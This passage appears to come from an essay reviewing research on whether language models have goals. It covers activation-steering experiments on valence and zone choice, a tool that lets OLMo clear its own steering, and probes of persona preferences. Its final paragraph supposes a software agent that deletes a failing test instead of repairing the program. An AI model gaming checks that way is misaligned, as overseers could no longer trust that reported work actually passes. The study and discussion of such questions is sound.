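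As a side effect of the training, the models wrote code with fewer comments when the researchers asked them to use their favoured word in variable names, as if they had become more confident about the programming. The estimate can therefore go up for reasons unrelated to the task. An agent can also only sense that things are going well if it is already trying to do something, so this sense is better evidence of how a model pursues a goal than of why it has one.

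### Acting on a state that leaves no words

Berg and Kaiser tried to give a model something like a good or bad experience and see whether it affected the model's later choices. They collected short first-person passages that expressed contentment, relief, dread and other states, and subtracted a model's average activations for the negative passages from those for the positive ones. They used this difference to steer seven models.

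A model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers steered it only during its visits to one of them. After the visits, they switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. Models tended to choose the steered zone if the steering had been positive and avoid it if the steering had been negative.

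The obvious explanation is that the models were reading their own descriptions, which gave a zone birdsong and a brook under positive steering, and flickering lights and a crushing silence under negative steering. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the models write everything without steering, and applied the steering only while the models reread their visits to one zone. This kept the words the same in every condition and changed only the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for each token as it reads so that it needn't calculate them again.

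They measured the effect with a *choice margin*:

margin = log(probability of the steered zone / probability of the other zone)

The margin is 0 if the two zones are equally likely, and about 0.41 if the steered zone has a probability of 60% and the other 40%. The hidden difference's contribution is the margin with a steered cache minus the margin with an ordinary one.

This contribution rose with the strength of the steering in five of the seven models, but the effect was unclear in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, so the steering hadn't simply made the model more likely to output one name. Steering along directions for indoor and outdoor, large and small, or fast and slow had less effect in those five models. The models could usually still repeat what they had written about a zone, so the steering had changed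 how they treated the zone more than what they could recall about it.

The researchers compared versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different stages of training. Before any fine-tuning, the hidden effect was very small. Most of it appeared during *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The direction for valence hardly changed, so training seems to have connected an existing representation to choice. This poses a problem for Butlin's view that goals come from learning what one's actions lead to, because the model learned from fixed pairs of answers, and the reinforcement learning that followed slightly weakened the effect.

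The researchers also gave OLMo a tool that cleared the steering from its next reply, without telling it what the steering did. OLMo used the tool in about 35% of rounds under strong negative steering and 21% under weaker negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under steering in random directions. In one of these rounds, it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. It showed little tendency to seek positive states. After strong positive steering, it turned the steering back on in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when there had been no steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

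OLMo could read its own replies, which negative steering makes gloomy. It may well have reset the steering because the gloom was spoiling its work, as a conscientious assistant might, rather than to escape something unpleasant. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of the hidden state. They could separate the two by keeping the replies fixed, as they did with the zones.

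### A good place or a good experience

If the steering gave the model a good or bad experience, we would expect it to matter who had the experience. Berg and Kaiser therefore rewrote the visits so that someone called Maya made them, and steered the model while it read about her. The effect on the model's own choice was almost the same as when it had made the visits itself, with ratios between the two effects of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models.

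When the model and Maya both visited the zones in the same conversation, the model's choice depended somewhat more on its own visits, and its prediction of Maya's choice depended more on hers. But the steering changed the model's prediction of what a third person, Sam, would choose by at least as much as it changed the model's own choice, even though Sam had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly makes the zone itself seem good or bad to anyone who might choose it.

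This counts against the idea that the models were seeking or avoiding experiences of their own, but not against their having goals. People also avoid a restaurant because a friend had a terrible meal there. If evaluativists such as Carruthers are right, value normally attaches to things in the world rather than to our experiences of them.

The result for Sam suggests that the cache may contain something like the belief that Zone K7 is pleasant, which the model uses to predict what anyone, including itself, would do. Believing that a place is pleasant is different from preferring it. One could test for such a belief by telling the model that Sam loves bleak and frightening places. If positive steering then made the model expect Sam to avoid the zone, the hidden trace in the cache would be information about the zone. To test whether the model itself prefers pleasant places, one could give it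 a persona with the same taste as Sam and see whether its own choice reversed, as Gemma's preferences did under the evil persona.

None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything, and Berg and Kaiser don't claim that they do. But on a functional view of value, a state has at least part of what valuing requires if it lasts, it makes a model choose one place over another, and training has connected it to choice.

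### The network, the persona or the conversation

With a language model, we have to ask whose goal it is, because the same network runs in many conversations at once and can be a helpful assistant in one and a villain in another. This question doesn't come up for the rat trying to reach the food in the maze, because there is only one rat.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a single goal of the network, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all this variety. But that goal fits almost anything a model does. A model that picks harmful tasks because a user asked it to play a villain is also pleasing the user. The suggestion doesn't help us predict which task a mathematician persona will choose until we add what that persona likes, and then most of the prediction comes from the persona's preferences.

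Gilg and colleagues tested a different version of the idea, that the assistant's preferences lie beneath every other persona. If so, a probe trained on one persona should err towards the assistant's preferences when it misjudges another's. Instead, it mostly erred towards the persona it was trained on. After the researchers allowed for that, the errors leaned slightly more towards the mathematician than towards the assistant, and about as much towards two other personas as towards the assistant. The results don't suggest that the assistant is the model's underlying character, though the test can't rule out some other goal that all the personas share.

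Gilg and colleagues think that personas are more likely than models to be things whose lives can go well or badly, because each persona has fairly consistent preferences. However, different personas' preferences seem to depend partly on the same mechanisms. When the researchers trained a probe on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, its average correlation with a new persona's preferences rose from 0.49 to 0.71.

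Some preferences belong to a single conversation rather than to the network or the persona. A liking for Zone K7 exists only in the cache of one conversation, and the same assistant in a new conversation has no reason to prefer it. The same is true of the software agent's goal of fixing a particular bug. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each session as a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess has no interest in the poetry another is writing. That works for chess and poetry, but Gemma's dislike of helping with bribery appears across sessions, so it is more natural to attribute it to the assistant.

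We can therefore locate a goal by finding out what has to change for it to disappear. Suppose a software agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. If it does this only after a user has complained about slow progress, the explanation is probably in that conversation. If it does this in most conversations but stops when given a different persona, the persona is the more likely explanation. If it does this whatever persona it has, there may be a goal, or at least a habit, in the network itself.
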